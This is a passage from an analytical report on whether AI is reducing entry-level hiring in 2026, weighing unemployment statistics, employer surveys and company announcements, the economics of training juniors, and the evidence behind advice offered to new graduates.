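Rates for recent graduates avoid this problem, but the published figures vary because researchers define the group differently. The New York Fed's 5.6% rate for early 2026 includes graduates up to age 27, many of whom have been working for years.

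The economists Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu put the rate at 7.3% in summer 2026, in a study published by the Munich research institute CESifo. According to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), they looked only at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were not studying further, and only at summers, when many of them have just graduated. The difference between 5.6% and 7.3% is therefore not a sign of sudden deterioration.

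Fairlie and Wu compared the summers from 2022 to 2026. The rate was 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, and they conclude that 7.3% was "not unusually high relative to earlier summers". Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made no material difference. They also compared recent graduates with people of the same age without degrees and with graduates aged 30 to 49, and sorted jobs by their exposure to AI. None of these comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in trends.

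The range is not a very demanding test, because only the first of the five summers came before ChatGPT. If AI had already reduced hiring by 2024, high graduate unemployment that year would make 2026 look normal. The rate is a full point higher than in 2022. The comparisons with other groups are more informative, because they allow for a job market that has weakened for everyone, but they rely on the household survey that reaches a few dozen young programmers a month. It would probably detect only a large effect on particular occupations.

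The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the main cause. It adds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong recent employment growth. The rise in unemployment across both groups is a fair argument for a broader cause. The growth figure is less useful here, because an occupation can grow while its employers hire fewer beginners, as happened in the most exposed quintile in the ADP sample.

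Unemployment can also stay flat while the Stanford gap grows. For example, 200 young workers might be expected to split evenly between exposed occupations and others. If five of them can't find programming jobs and become nursing assistants instead, nobody is unemployed, but the exposed group has 95 workers and the other has 105. The exposed group is then nearly 10% smaller, because each person who switches both shrinks it and enlarges the group it is compared with. The five may well have lost pay and prospects, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

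### The missing white-collar jobs

In *1m+ missing jobs*, published by the news site Axios in November 2026, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, roughly 4.5% below the 33.4 million expected on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

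The figures come from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers train for an economy with AI. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says that two dozen large companies and philanthropies support the non-profit. Its mission gives it some reason to expect disruption from AI.

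The 1.5 million is not a count of beginners. Less than half of it is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is expected growth that did not happen. Extending the trend from 2019 assumes that, had nothing else changed, office work would have kept growing at its old pace through a pandemic and a wave of retirements. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This matches the Stanford and Census findings, but dismissals would produce the same shortfall.

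In its report, the Burning Glass Institute cautions that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the gap. The subtitle on its website, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is less careful.

The report's evidence on entry-level work is more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If those figures are percentages of the share itself rather than percentage points, an industry where 40% of advertisements were entry-level would now have about 37% to 39%. That is consistent with weaker demand for juniors, but far from the disappearance of entry-level jobs.

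### Real conflicts and the data that could settle them

Unemployment can stay flat and total employment can grow while fewer young people work in exposed jobs. The most serious conflict is between the ADP sample and the national survey. They measure nearly the same thing over the same two years, but their results differ by a factor of six, or about three without the survey's weights.

The data may also conflict on whether the decline is continuing. Tucker found that hiring rates had recovered, which would mean that young employment in exposed industries was levelling off by early 2025 if departures had also returned to their usual rate. In the ADP data, however, the gap kept widening for at least another year. The two series barely overlap after early 2025, so later quarters of the Census records should show which pattern holds more widely.

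The evidence on layoffs is also somewhat mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that reduced hiring explains the gap, but they cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs. Both findings could be right, since the California workers are not all young and the state has an unusually large technology industry.

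According to the Stanford researchers, the ideal data would frequently record every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. No American source does this. Census records cover far more employers than ADP's data but, unlike ADP's, don't include occupations. Adding an occupation code to the wage reports that employers already file would supply most of what is missing.

Later rounds of the American Community Survey could help sooner, especially if researchers follow the Census Bureau's advice and compare shares instead of totals. In the ADP sample, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022, and the published growth rates imply that this share fell to about 52% by June 2026. A fall of around five points in the national survey would suggest that the payroll figures are reasonably representative of the country. If the share hardly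 moved, the 19% would mostly reflect something particular to ADP's clients.

Neither result would establish the cause. To do that, researchers would need to know which employers use AI and for what, and link this to complete records of whom they hire. A large Danish study comes closer to this than any American study. According to SIEPR, the Danish study linked workers' use of AI to their firms and found that tasks had changed but employment, hours and earnings had not. Denmark is small and its labour market differs from America's, so the study doesn't settle what is happening in America, but it shows that firms can reorganise work around AI without an immediate effect on jobs.

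## How employers responded

Payroll records show that companies hired fewer young people for AI-exposed jobs, but they don't show managers' reasons. Executives' public statements offer a little evidence of those reasons. However, their comments on junior hiring in 2026 mostly addressed a broader claim than the Stanford study's, and the main company announcements came before the August 2026 revision.

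### Replies to the study and to a bigger claim

McKinsey recruits graduates and advises other companies that do. In *Building expertise in the age of AI*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, its consultants Bryan Hancock and Charlotte Seiler cite the study's November 2025 figure, a 16% relative decline, and say that AI's share of the blame is contested. They argue that employers needn't wait for economists to settle this, because if beginners no longer learn by doing routine work alongside experienced colleagues, companies have a training problem whether the cause is AI or remote work. This is a sensible reading for an employer, though it also suits a firm that sells advice on reorganising work.

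Other executives were responding to predictions that entry-level work would end, which the Stanford researchers had not made. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced in late April 2026 that the company was hiring 1,000 new graduates and interns. On X, he contrasted this with predictions that AI would kill entry-level jobs, as Fore reported in *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire* (2026). In October, Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) contrasted a new survey with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

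A company can point to its new recruits to rebut a forecast like Amodei's, but not to rebut the Stanford study, which already counts large numbers of recruits and examines how many more there might have been without AI.

### What employers said they planned

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), whose members include university careers offices and companies that recruit graduates, surveys employers about their hiring plans. In November 2025, NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025) reported that employers expected to hire 1.6% more graduates than from the previous year's class. By April, NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) put the expected increase at 5.6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because NACE had switched from the mean to the median. The autumn median was a 2.4% decrease, so the median rose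 by eight percentage points between the two reports.

More than a third of employers planned to hire additional graduates, up from a quarter in the autumn. According to NACE's *Employers Expect to Hire 5.6% More New College Graduates This Year* (2026), the main reasons were company growth and succession planning (preparing people to replace those who leave). The expected 5.6% increase is encouraging for graduates, but it is little help in assessing the Stanford gap because it covers every kind of job, exposed to AI or not. In an overview posted the same month, NACE (2026) also described the growth as uneven across industries.

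Other surveys seem to contradict each other. Fore (2026), in *Gen Z’s hiring hell is real*, reported on a poll of 600 recruiters by the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs a business school entrance test. One in three employers said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. In October, International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026) reported a much more optimistic result from a survey of 400 American chief executives by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In the October survey by the recruitment firm Korn Ferry, covered by Human Resources Director, 81% of firms planned more early-career hiring over the next two years.

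These answers can all be honest, because an employer can replace some junior roles and add others, and the KPMG headline is about workers in general, not beginners. The percentages also count companies rather than jobs. If eight small firms each add one junior and two large firms each cut ten, 80% of the firms are hiring more juniors, but there are 12 fewer junior jobs overall. Korn Ferry makes money from recruitment, so it has reason to publicise good news about hiring.

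The term "entry-level" is also ambiguous. In the same Korn Ferry survey, 76% of recruitment leaders said that entry-level jobs were not disappearing from their organisations. But the consulting and accounting firm PwC describes a trend it calls "seniorization", in which employers ask for more in roles that they still call entry-level. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, summed up the result as work that young people can't get. If a company gives its junior vacancy to a 29-year-old with five years' experience, the recruiter can truthfully say that the job still exists, even though the Stanford study, which groups workers by age, records one fewer young worker.

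### What companies did

The only definite reduction is at PwC. *Can New Graduates Compete With AI?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the firm cut the number of locations where it hires entry-level staff from 72 to 13. Graduate hiring may not have fallen by the same proportion, because PwC might have closed small intakes and enlarged others.

In June, Ramesh (2026) reported in *Bank of America to hire 4,000 new recruits despite AI expansion* that the bank planned to take on nearly 4,000 interns and graduates. According to McKinsey Quarterly, this matched the year before. The table lists both reports alongside the announcements that Fore collected.

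| Employer | Reported | Junior recruitment | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | March 2026 | Hires beginners in 13 locations | Down from 72 |
| Salesforce | April 2026 | 1,000 graduates and interns | No earlier figure given |
| IBM | May 2026 | Entry-level hiring to triple | Up threefold, starting number not given |
| Amazon | May 2026 | 11,000 software engineering interns | In line with earlier years |
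| Bank of America | June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 interns and graduates | Same as 2025 |

IBM's is the only clear increase. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in October 2025 that the company would probably hire more college graduates over the following year than it had in the past few years. The Amazon, Salesforce and Bank of America figures include interns, who may not get permanent jobs.

Announcements like these are a poor sample of what employers do, because companies may publicize graduate recruitment but have little reason to announce that they left junior posts unfilled. The Stanford gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, so most of the decisions behind it would not have made the news.

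In late July, the Chinese portal 凤凰网 relayed a Wall Street Journal report that large American companies were planning to hire again. Sarah Franklin, who runs the HR software company Lattice, said many companies had stopped hiring juniors because they thought AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could do the work, but had since found that they still needed people. She said many of Lattice's thousands of customers were recruiting again, especially for junior positions, and that beginners are also cheaper.

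Franklin described employers cutting junior hiring in anticipation of what AI would do, which Hosseini and Lichtinger suspected but couldn't test. Her account suggests that part of the gap could close if those employers were wrong about AI. However, she sells software to personnel departments and gave no numbers. Few of the companies in the report planned to hire on a large scale, and several wanted specific people, such as experienced salespeople or staff with security clearance. The Stanford payroll data end in June 2026, too early to show whether junior hiring has recovered.

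### Why a company might hire fewer beginners

A single company looking a year or two ahead has good reasons to cut junior jobs. Suppose a junior analyst does work each week that would take a senior colleague 15 hours, but the senior spends five hours giving instructions and correcting mistakes. The junior saves the senior ten hours. If a language model can do the same work and the senior needs three hours to check it, the model saves 12 hours, probably for much less than the junior's salary. The main reason left to hire the junior is that they might become a senior analyst.

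According to McKinsey Quarterly, two senior Microsoft engineers, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, think coding agents give experienced engineers an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners, who lack the judgement to steer the agents and check their output. Brynjolfsson similarly told McKinsey that senior developers now define a problem, have a fleet of agents carry out the work and evaluate the results. Companies used to give the second of these steps to junior developers.

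In the same interview, Brynjolfsson said that companies using AI agents were spending tens of millions of dollars on tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, and had trouble predicting what a task would cost.

Job openings are scarce enough that employers can insist on experience, whether or not AI does any of the work. In April 2026, Zillman reported that advertisements on Indeed for software developers were 29% below their pre-pandemic level, and those for data and analytics jobs were 38% below.

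Uncertainty is another reason to wait. About half of the respondents to the Korn Ferry survey didn't know how their entry-level roles would change. A graduate may take two years to become fully productive, and a manager who doesn't know what the job will involve by then risks training someone for work that no longer exists. Postponing the hire does the employer little harm if there will be plenty of graduates next year, but it hurts the graduates much more.

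Spending on AI can also leave employers with less money for wages. Zillman gives the example of Oracle, which laid off workers in spring 2026 while spending billions on data centres, though those laid off were not necessarily juniors.

### What headcount savings leave out

Brynjolfsson complains that managers measure the wrong thing. He told McKinsey about a chief financial officer who proposed to measure the return on AI better by asking each department how many jobs AI had saved. Brynjolfsson replied that this was only one, very narrow measure.

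Productivity is output divided by input, and headcount measures only the input. Suppose ten people produce 100 reports a month, or ten each. If AI lets eight people produce the same 100, productivity rises to 12.5 reports each. It also rises to 12.5 if all ten stay and produce 125. The finance officer's method would record a saving of two jobs in the first case and nothing in the second, though the second could be worth more.

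The extra 25 reports could also be worth less than the two salaries, since the saving is certain and the reports have value only if somebody wants them. Brynjolfsson calls going straight for efficiency "a little lazy", which is a bit unfair to a company whose customers aren't asking for more. His argument is strongest where customers would buy better service or new products that managers overlook because these are hard to measure.

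He gave another example of short-sightedness, this time about experts rather than juniors. After his customer support study found that AI helped novices most, some call-centre managers told him they could now hire fewer highly skilled agents, even though the AI assistant had learned from those agents.

### The pyramid and the diamond

Many professional firms are shaped like a pyramid, with a broad base of juniors, fewer managers and a handful of partners or directors. Juniors do routine work in return for a chance to move up. Brynjolfsson called this an "implicit contract" between young people and employers in *Danger of the diamond*, a March 2026 article from the Swiss business school IMD. If AI takes over the routine work and the firm stops recruiting juniors, the middle becomes the widest part. "When the pyramid becomes a diamond," he warned, "you're in for trouble downstream," because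 this year's recruits would normally become the managers the firm needs in ten years.

In the ADP payroll sample, the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11%. If a firm with 100 juniors, 60 people in the middle and 20 at the top lost the same share of its juniors, it would have 89 left and still be a pyramid, with a narrower base. Some firms have surely cut much further, and Brynjolfsson was describing companies he had seen when he told McKinsey that the flat base "isn't there anymore". But the average decline in his own data is much smaller.

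The warning also depends on companies needing about as many senior people in the future as they do now. If AI improves enough to do much of senior people's work too, a firm that stops recruiting juniors now may have the right number of managers later. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but training too many people is easier to correct than training too few. A company can reduce its intake or let some people go, but training a manager with ten years' experience takes at least ten years. The alternative is to try to hire one from a competitor.

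Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has written books with Brynjolfsson, says in Fore's article that people learn difficult office work by helping someone good at it with the routine parts. Automating those parts too quickly, he argues, removes that apprenticeship. He adds that companies that cut junior hiring lose "the most enthusiastic power users of AI in your organization".

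The point about apprenticeship is stronger than the one about enthusiasm. To support the latter, Fore cites a Deloitte study in which 76% of Generation Z, the generation now starting work, had used a standalone AI tool, more than any older group. But having used a chatbot doesn't mean someone knows how to improve a company's work with one. Employers don't seem to value the skill much either. NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a Gallup and Lumina Foundation poll in which 2,500 people who make hiring decisions overwhelmingly valued communication and critical thinking in new recruits over the ability to use AI tools. McAfee also co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses work out their return on AI, so he has a commercial interest in how they adopt it.

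Warnings of this kind have become common. In July, International Business Times UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* (2026) reported one from the World Economic Forum and PwC that companies hiring fewer graduates risk running short of future leaders and specialists. PwC itself cut its entry-level hiring locations from 72 to 13. The warning and the cuts can be consistent, because a firm can believe that its industry trains too few people and still lose money by training more itself.

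### Who pays to train a beginner

Brynjolfsson calls this partly a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The problem is an old one that AI could make worse.

An accounting firm spends $150,000 on a graduate's wages and supervision over two years. Her routine work in that time is worth $130,000, so training her costs the firm $20,000. Once trained, she is worth $90,000 more to the firm over the next few years than it pays her. But a rival can hire her away by offering an extra $30,000. If there is an even chance that she leaves, the firm can expect to recover half of the $90,000, or $45,000. That is $25,000 more than the training cost, so it hires her.

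Now suppose a language model can do part of her routine work cheaply, and what she produces while learning is worth only $100,000. Training her then costs $50,000 instead of $20,000.

| Outcome | Firm that could train her | Rival | Graduate | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She trains and stays | +$40,000 | 0 | 0 | +$40,000 |
| She trains and the rival hires her | −$50,000 | +$60,000 | +$30,000 | +$40,000 |
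| Nobody trains her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training the junior accountant still creates $40,000 of value, whoever ends up employing her. But the firm now has an even chance of losing her, which gives it an expected loss of $5,000, so it doesn't hire her. Its rivals make the same calculation and don't hire trainees either, so a few years later all of the firms are bidding for experienced accountants whom none of them trained.

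In principle, the graduate could pay for her own training by accepting a lower starting salary, as the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s. If she took $10,000 less, the firm would again expect to gain from hiring her. The ADP sample shows little sign of this, as base pay has hardly moved. Graduates with rent and student loans may not be able to afford the cut, and employers may worry that low offers would hurt morale. Public money, which Brynjolfsson favours, could also make up the difference.

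Hancock and Seiler respond to the poaching problem in McKinsey Quarterly by arguing that good training is partly specific to the firm. An accountant who has learned one firm's clients, past cases and ways of working is worth less to other firms. In the example, if she were worth only $25,000 to the rival, it would lose money by paying the $30,000 needed to lure her.

That is partly right, but much of what makes a senior accountant valuable, such as spotting an implausible figure or calming an angry client, is useful at any firm. The same article says that the employees most engaged with AI are the most likely to leave, because other companies want them. Hancock and Seiler also list the drawbacks of not training anyone, including too few successors for senior staff and slower adoption of AI. Those drawbacks are real, but a firm that expects to hire other firms' trainees may think it can avoid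 them.

### Redesigned junior jobs

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to make a beginner's time more valuable now that routine work is worth less. Korn Ferry recommends reviewing each junior role and deciding which tasks to automate, which to do with AI's help and which to protect because people learn from them. Human Resources Director gives the example of junior recruiters, who need earlier training in advising managers and building trust with candidates because AI can already schedule interviews and do a first screening. The protected category is useful because a company that looks only at cost would automate those tasks too, and might not notice what it had lost until years later.

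Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring beginners, accept that this reduces capacity at first, and make the beginners' growth an explicit goal. They borrow the idea of a preceptor, a senior clinician who supervises new nurses or doctors until they can practise alone. A senior engineer would work with a few juniors and an AI tool, and watch which of the tool's suggestions the juniors accept, reject or misjudge. Molly Kinder, who studies AI's effects on work, has proposed something like a medical residency for office jobs, with a protected period of training and set steps towards independence.

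Hancock and Seiler call their version the answer-key model. The junior attempts a task alone, an AI system assesses the attempt, and a manager discusses the differences. One property company had an AI agent that wrote more thorough market assessments than any beginner could. The company still sent its juniors out to walk the neighbourhoods, study the traffic and write their own assessments, which they compared with the agent's. Bank of America is trying simulations instead. Josh Bronstein, its head of global talent, wants young bankers to use them to practise the judgement they would once have gained from a year or two of routine tasks.

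The evidence that these methods work comes mostly from medicine. McKinsey Quarterly describes clinical studies in which giving doctors a language model barely improved their diagnoses in the long run. When the doctors had to compare their reasoning with the model's and reconcile the two, their later performance rose to the level of the model working alone. In another experiment, first-year medical students spent five days answering AI-generated case questions with automated feedback. On the diagnoses they had practised, they then did better than second-year students, even two weeks later.

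By contrast, workers who used generative AI for technical tasks beyond their own ability could no longer do them once they lost access to the tool. So Brynjolfsson's remark to McKinsey that AI "can be a great teacher" seems to be true only when people try the problem first instead of just taking the answer.

These results about learning are promising, but they are limited evidence about junior hiring. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, and a student can find out which, but it may not be clear for years, if ever, whether an analyst was right to recommend closing a branch. Hancock and Seiler suggest treating a shrinking difference between the junior's work and the AI's as evidence that the junior is developing judgement, but it could equally mean that the junior has learned to imitate the AI, including its mistakes. An employer might also ask why it should pay for months of training to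 bring a person up to the level of software it already has. The best answer is that the person can catch the software's errors, but the medical results, as McKinsey Quarterly describes them, don't establish that.

The methods also take a lot of managers' time, which companies hoped to save. A preceptor would have to give formal feedback nearly every day, but in a survey of 5,500 workers in ten countries for McKinsey, more than half said they got it once a year or never.

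## The advice given to graduates

Redesigned junior jobs help only the people who get them. Graduates who are still looking for work have received plenty of advice, most of it published before the August 2026 revision.

A Stanford student with no job lined up asked Brynjolfsson, "Is my generation doomed?" He told McKinsey that he tried to offer her some hope. He said that many jobs were disappearing but opportunities were appearing too, and that graduates would need more "agency and aggressiveness" to take them. Nobody would tell them what their job was: "You have to be the creator." In his final class he told students that "AI" should make them think of "amplifying intention", the slogan that Business Today reported, because people who know what they want to do can now do much more of it.

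### Creating a job

In *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs. Here's How to Surf the Wave*, Anne Chow (2026) suggests that graduates who can't find the job they want start a small business. Chow, who teaches executives at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, points out that an AI tool can now build a website from a two-paragraph description. Even a tiny business shows a hiring manager that its founder has initiative.

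Following this advice while applying for jobs is sensible and cheap, but it is much less certain to work as a replacement for a job. Neither Chow nor Brynjolfsson gives figures on how many graduates make a living this way.

Freelance work gives some idea of the competition. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied eight months of bids on Freelancer.com, where workers from around the world compete for short remote jobs. In web programming and internet marketing, a typical job attracted about 51 bids. The average bidder made 20.5 bids and won 0.11 jobs, or about one job per 190 bids. Many bidders were probably not very serious, so a capable graduate might do better. But the site ranks bids partly by past reviews, which beginners don't have.

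The advice also suits some graduates better than others. Someone leaving Stanford can usually count on useful contacts, and perhaps on parents who can pay the rent for a year. Hosseini, who co-wrote the Harvard study of firms that adopted AI, said in an article posted by Ohio State University (2026) in January that graduates of mid-tier universities are hit hardest. He explained that they are relatively expensive to hire but less skilled than graduates of the most prestigious universities.

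### Learning to direct AI

Graduates could use small projects to practise defining problems for AI agents and evaluating the results, as Brynjolfsson says senior developers now do. Johnson recommends publishing such projects online for employers to see, each with a short note on the problem, the process and the prompts. *The New Resume*, a guide from Florida Tech, which sells online degrees, calls AI literacy a "baseline expectation". Chow agrees, comparing it to knowing how to use a spreadsheet, but adds that a skill everyone has won't set anyone apart.

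The best evidence that AI skills help comes from Stephany, Teutloff and Leone's *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026). They showed 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, pairs of invented CVs for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer, and asked which candidate they would interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 percentage points. If the two CVs were otherwise equal, that would raise the chance from 50% to roughly 60%.

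Having a certificate helped applicants little more than just claiming AI skills, so most graduates can probably save the course fee. The exception was office assistants without a degree, whose chances rose by up to 25 points with a university certificate. Recruiters who often used AI gave much more credit for AI skills, and those hiring graphic designers gave less.

These results say less about beginners than they seem to. Even the younger candidates were about 32, and the office assistants among them had three to five years' experience. The recruiters were also choosing between imaginary people at no cost to themselves. (Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work, and Microsoft would presumably be happy for people to learn AI skills.)

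For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent British employers 1,185 applications for entry-level jobs, some with AI qualifications on the CV and some without. The blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026) reports no significant difference overall between the two groups. In marketing, 16% of the applications with AI qualifications led to an interview, compared with 7% of the others, but the study covered six types of job, so one or two such differences could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, hiring professionals took the qualifications as a sign of better technical skills and worse social skills.

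The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and employers may well care more now. An older British experiment did find a benefit. The economist Nick Drydakis sent the CVs of real economics students to more than 1,300 firms, and the students who had taken a module on AI in business did better, according to the research institute IZA.

In a 2026 survey by Strada, an education non-profit, AI literacy came last among the things employers looked for in new graduates. AI skills do attract high pay, but the HR software company Rework points out that the premium goes to specialists and experienced staff. It makes sense for graduates to mention AI skills on a CV, but there is little reason to expect those skills to make up for a lack of experience.

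### Getting experience early

Johnson expects internships to become the first step in a career as junior jobs shrink. This seems to follow from the Stanford theory about codified and tacit knowledge. However, the payroll result for tacit knowledge doesn't show that a summer internship gives a 22-year-old enough of it to matter, because the result concerns experienced workers who had spent years acquiring it.

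Wages offer a little more support. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares American pay in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with pay in the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release. For people about three years into their careers, the pay gain from another year of experience rose by about a quarter of a percentage point more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. At 25 years it fell slightly. The economists suggest that judgement is worth more when book knowledge is easy to get, and that some older routines have become obsolete.

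The effect is small. For someone earning $60,000, it comes to about $160 for an extra year. The study covers only people who have a job, and it measures experience as time since leaving education, so internships during college don't count.

Evidence about what recruiters want is more direct. In Strada's survey, employers preferred work experience, such as an internship or a final-year project, to perfect grades plus academic awards. Prentus (2026), which sells software to university careers offices, cited NACE figures showing that students with paid internships received more job offers and better pay. Some of that advantage must come from selection, because companies choose interns they might later want to hire. Still, internships seem to be the best-supported advice for those who can get one, though employers limit the number of internships too.

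Chow tells graduates to look for companies that still want juniors, and names Reddit, IBM, Dropbox, Cloudflare and LinkedIn. She also lists PwC, which she says has recommitted to entry-level hiring in about 20% of its locations. This is probably the same policy as the cut from 72 locations to 13, since 13 is 18% of 72. She also cites a British Standards Institution poll in which 39% of 850 business leaders said they had reduced or cut entry-level roles because of AI. The majority had not, so graduates can try many employers besides the well-known ones.

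Graduates could also apply for jobs in an office, which neither Chow nor Johnson suggests. NPR cites a New York Fed analysis in which companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for work that people can do remotely. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found some sign that unemployment in summer 2026 was related to remote work. The causes of the Stanford gap are in dispute, but a beginner would probably learn more in an office anyway.

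### Choosing less exposed work

Graduates could move into occupations less exposed to AI, where young people's employment has grown. How well this works depends heavily on whether they trained for the work or took it because nothing else was available.

The best evidence on this comes from the Census Bureau. In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) linked graduation records to employment records. They rated each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates typically entered before ChatGPT's release, and followed successive classes into work. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering were among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education were among the least, according to Palmer (2026) in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*.

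For the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of having any job in the first quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that employ these graduates, and the other half came from a shift into lower-paying industries, such as restaurants and retail.

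In *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, a Fortune article of 17 September, Gioino (2026) describes these graduates as working behind restaurant counters and shop tills. Some surely are, but the records give each employer's industry rather than each person's job, so a programmer at a supermarket's head office also counts as a retail worker. The fall in pay makes it unlikely that most of these graduates have jobs like the programmer's.

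The Census study also offers evidence about what causes the Stanford gap. It compares graduates with other graduates, so a job market equally bad for all graduates could not explain the difference, though a slump in technology hiring still could. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that earnings in the most exposed group had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and that the study can't separate AI from other causes. The outcomes also began to diverge immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly early if AI was the cause.

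Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, found almost no change in the share of computer science graduates working in computing and mathematical occupations. In the American Community Survey, that share in 2023 and 2024 was less than a percentage point below its pre-pandemic average. This result is compatible with the Census study's because the survey analysis covers graduates up to age 27, many of whom started work before 2022, while the Census study covers the first months after graduation.

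Graduates who take a poor first job are not necessarily stuck in it. In the Census study, graduates who entered the job market after ChatGPT's release changed jobs more often, and their losses shrank with time, though the most exposed had not fully recovered by the end of the data. But Gioino cites an analysis by Strada and the Burning Glass Institute in which 52% of graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45% were still in such jobs ten years later. This problem is much older than ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute notes that young graduates were more likely to be in non-graduate jobs in 2017 than they are now.

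Training for less exposed work from the start is good advice for an 18-year-old who would like to be a nurse. More than 75% of young people with a nursing degree work as nurses, according to NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?*. The advice is not much help to someone who has just finished an accounting degree and would have to pay for another one.

Low exposure doesn't guarantee good pay either. Fortune (2026) reported New York Fed figures showing that social services graduates earned $43,000 early in their careers. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, combined New York Fed pay data with the Census exposure ratings and found that computing graduates still earn more than most others. A 13% pay cut from $80,000 would leave $69,600. The risk of not finding a job narrows that advantage, but an exposure score is a poor reason for a student who likes programming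 and is good at it to switch to a low-paid field.

Students are already changing what they study, but it is not clear that they are moving towards work less exposed to AI. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell 8.4% in the year to spring 2026. According to Eckhardt and Goldschlag, growth in engineering and other exposed subjects had more than made up for the decline in computer science by 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs analysis that such shifts have usually taken a few years, partly because it is hard to change major late in a degree. The job market may also have changed by the time students who choose a subject now graduate.

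### Staying in education

Graduates are often advised during recessions to wait out a bad job market at university. This makes sense if hiring is likely to recover by the time the course ends. The gap found in the Stanford study has been widening for more than three years, and if AI is the main cause, there is no obvious reason for it to close during a two-year master's degree.

Johnson expects some graduates to go back to school but warns that "More school isn't necessarily the answer." The returns depend heavily on the subject. A study reported in Fortune (2026) put the return to a graduate degree in computer engineering at 2% after costs, partly because people who take one could earn more than $82,000 without it. Joseph Altonji, an economist who discussed the results, said the percentage gain is larger for people from lower-paid fields such as English.

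Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that each year of schooling used to raise pay by about 7.5% in occupations exposed to AI, and that this has fallen by roughly half a percentage point relative to less exposed work. Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague would once have earned about 35% more and would now earn about 32% more. The drop is too small to be much of a reason to avoid college. But these figures don't subtract tuition or the pay that students give up, so they don't show that another degree is worth its cost.

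Adding a subject to a first degree may do even less. In *Unbundling the Effects of College on First-Job Search*, Nunley and Seals (2024) sent 36,880 résumés from invented students to employers advertising business jobs in 2016 and 2017. Listing a minor in mathematics or history made no difference to how many employers replied.

### One hundred graduates and 80 posts

Jacqueline Kline had done most of what the advisers recommend. She had a new master's degree in communications from Florida State University, had completed several internships and networked, and had started applying before she graduated. By August 2026, she told NPR, she had applied for more than 500 entry-level jobs since December. She described "feeling like that's not enough".

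Irene Chang had sent about 450 applications for data analyst jobs, which led to about 19 interviews but no offers. Her résumé was getting her an interview about once in every 24 applications, so the trouble came at the interview stage. Some of it could be bad luck. If each interview gave her a one in ten chance of an offer, she would have had about a 14% chance of getting none from 19.

NPR sought people who were struggling, so Kline and Chang are not typical. Nearly half of the class of 2026 had an offer before graduating, according to NACE figures that Prentus cited. Sending hundreds of applications is also less unusual than it used to be, because AI has made them so easy to write. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that applications rose 45% in a year.

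Even so, their experience fits a simple problem with advice to individuals. Suppose 100 graduates apply for jobs in an exposed occupation, and employers now have 80 posts instead of 100. (That drop is close to the Stanford study's 19%, although the study counted everyone aged 22 to 25 on the payroll, not one year's vacancies.) Some of the graduates then take a course that makes employers prefer them.

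| Who takes the course | Hired with the course | Hired without it | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80 of 100 | 80 |
| 40 graduates | 40 of 40 | 40 of 60 | 80 |
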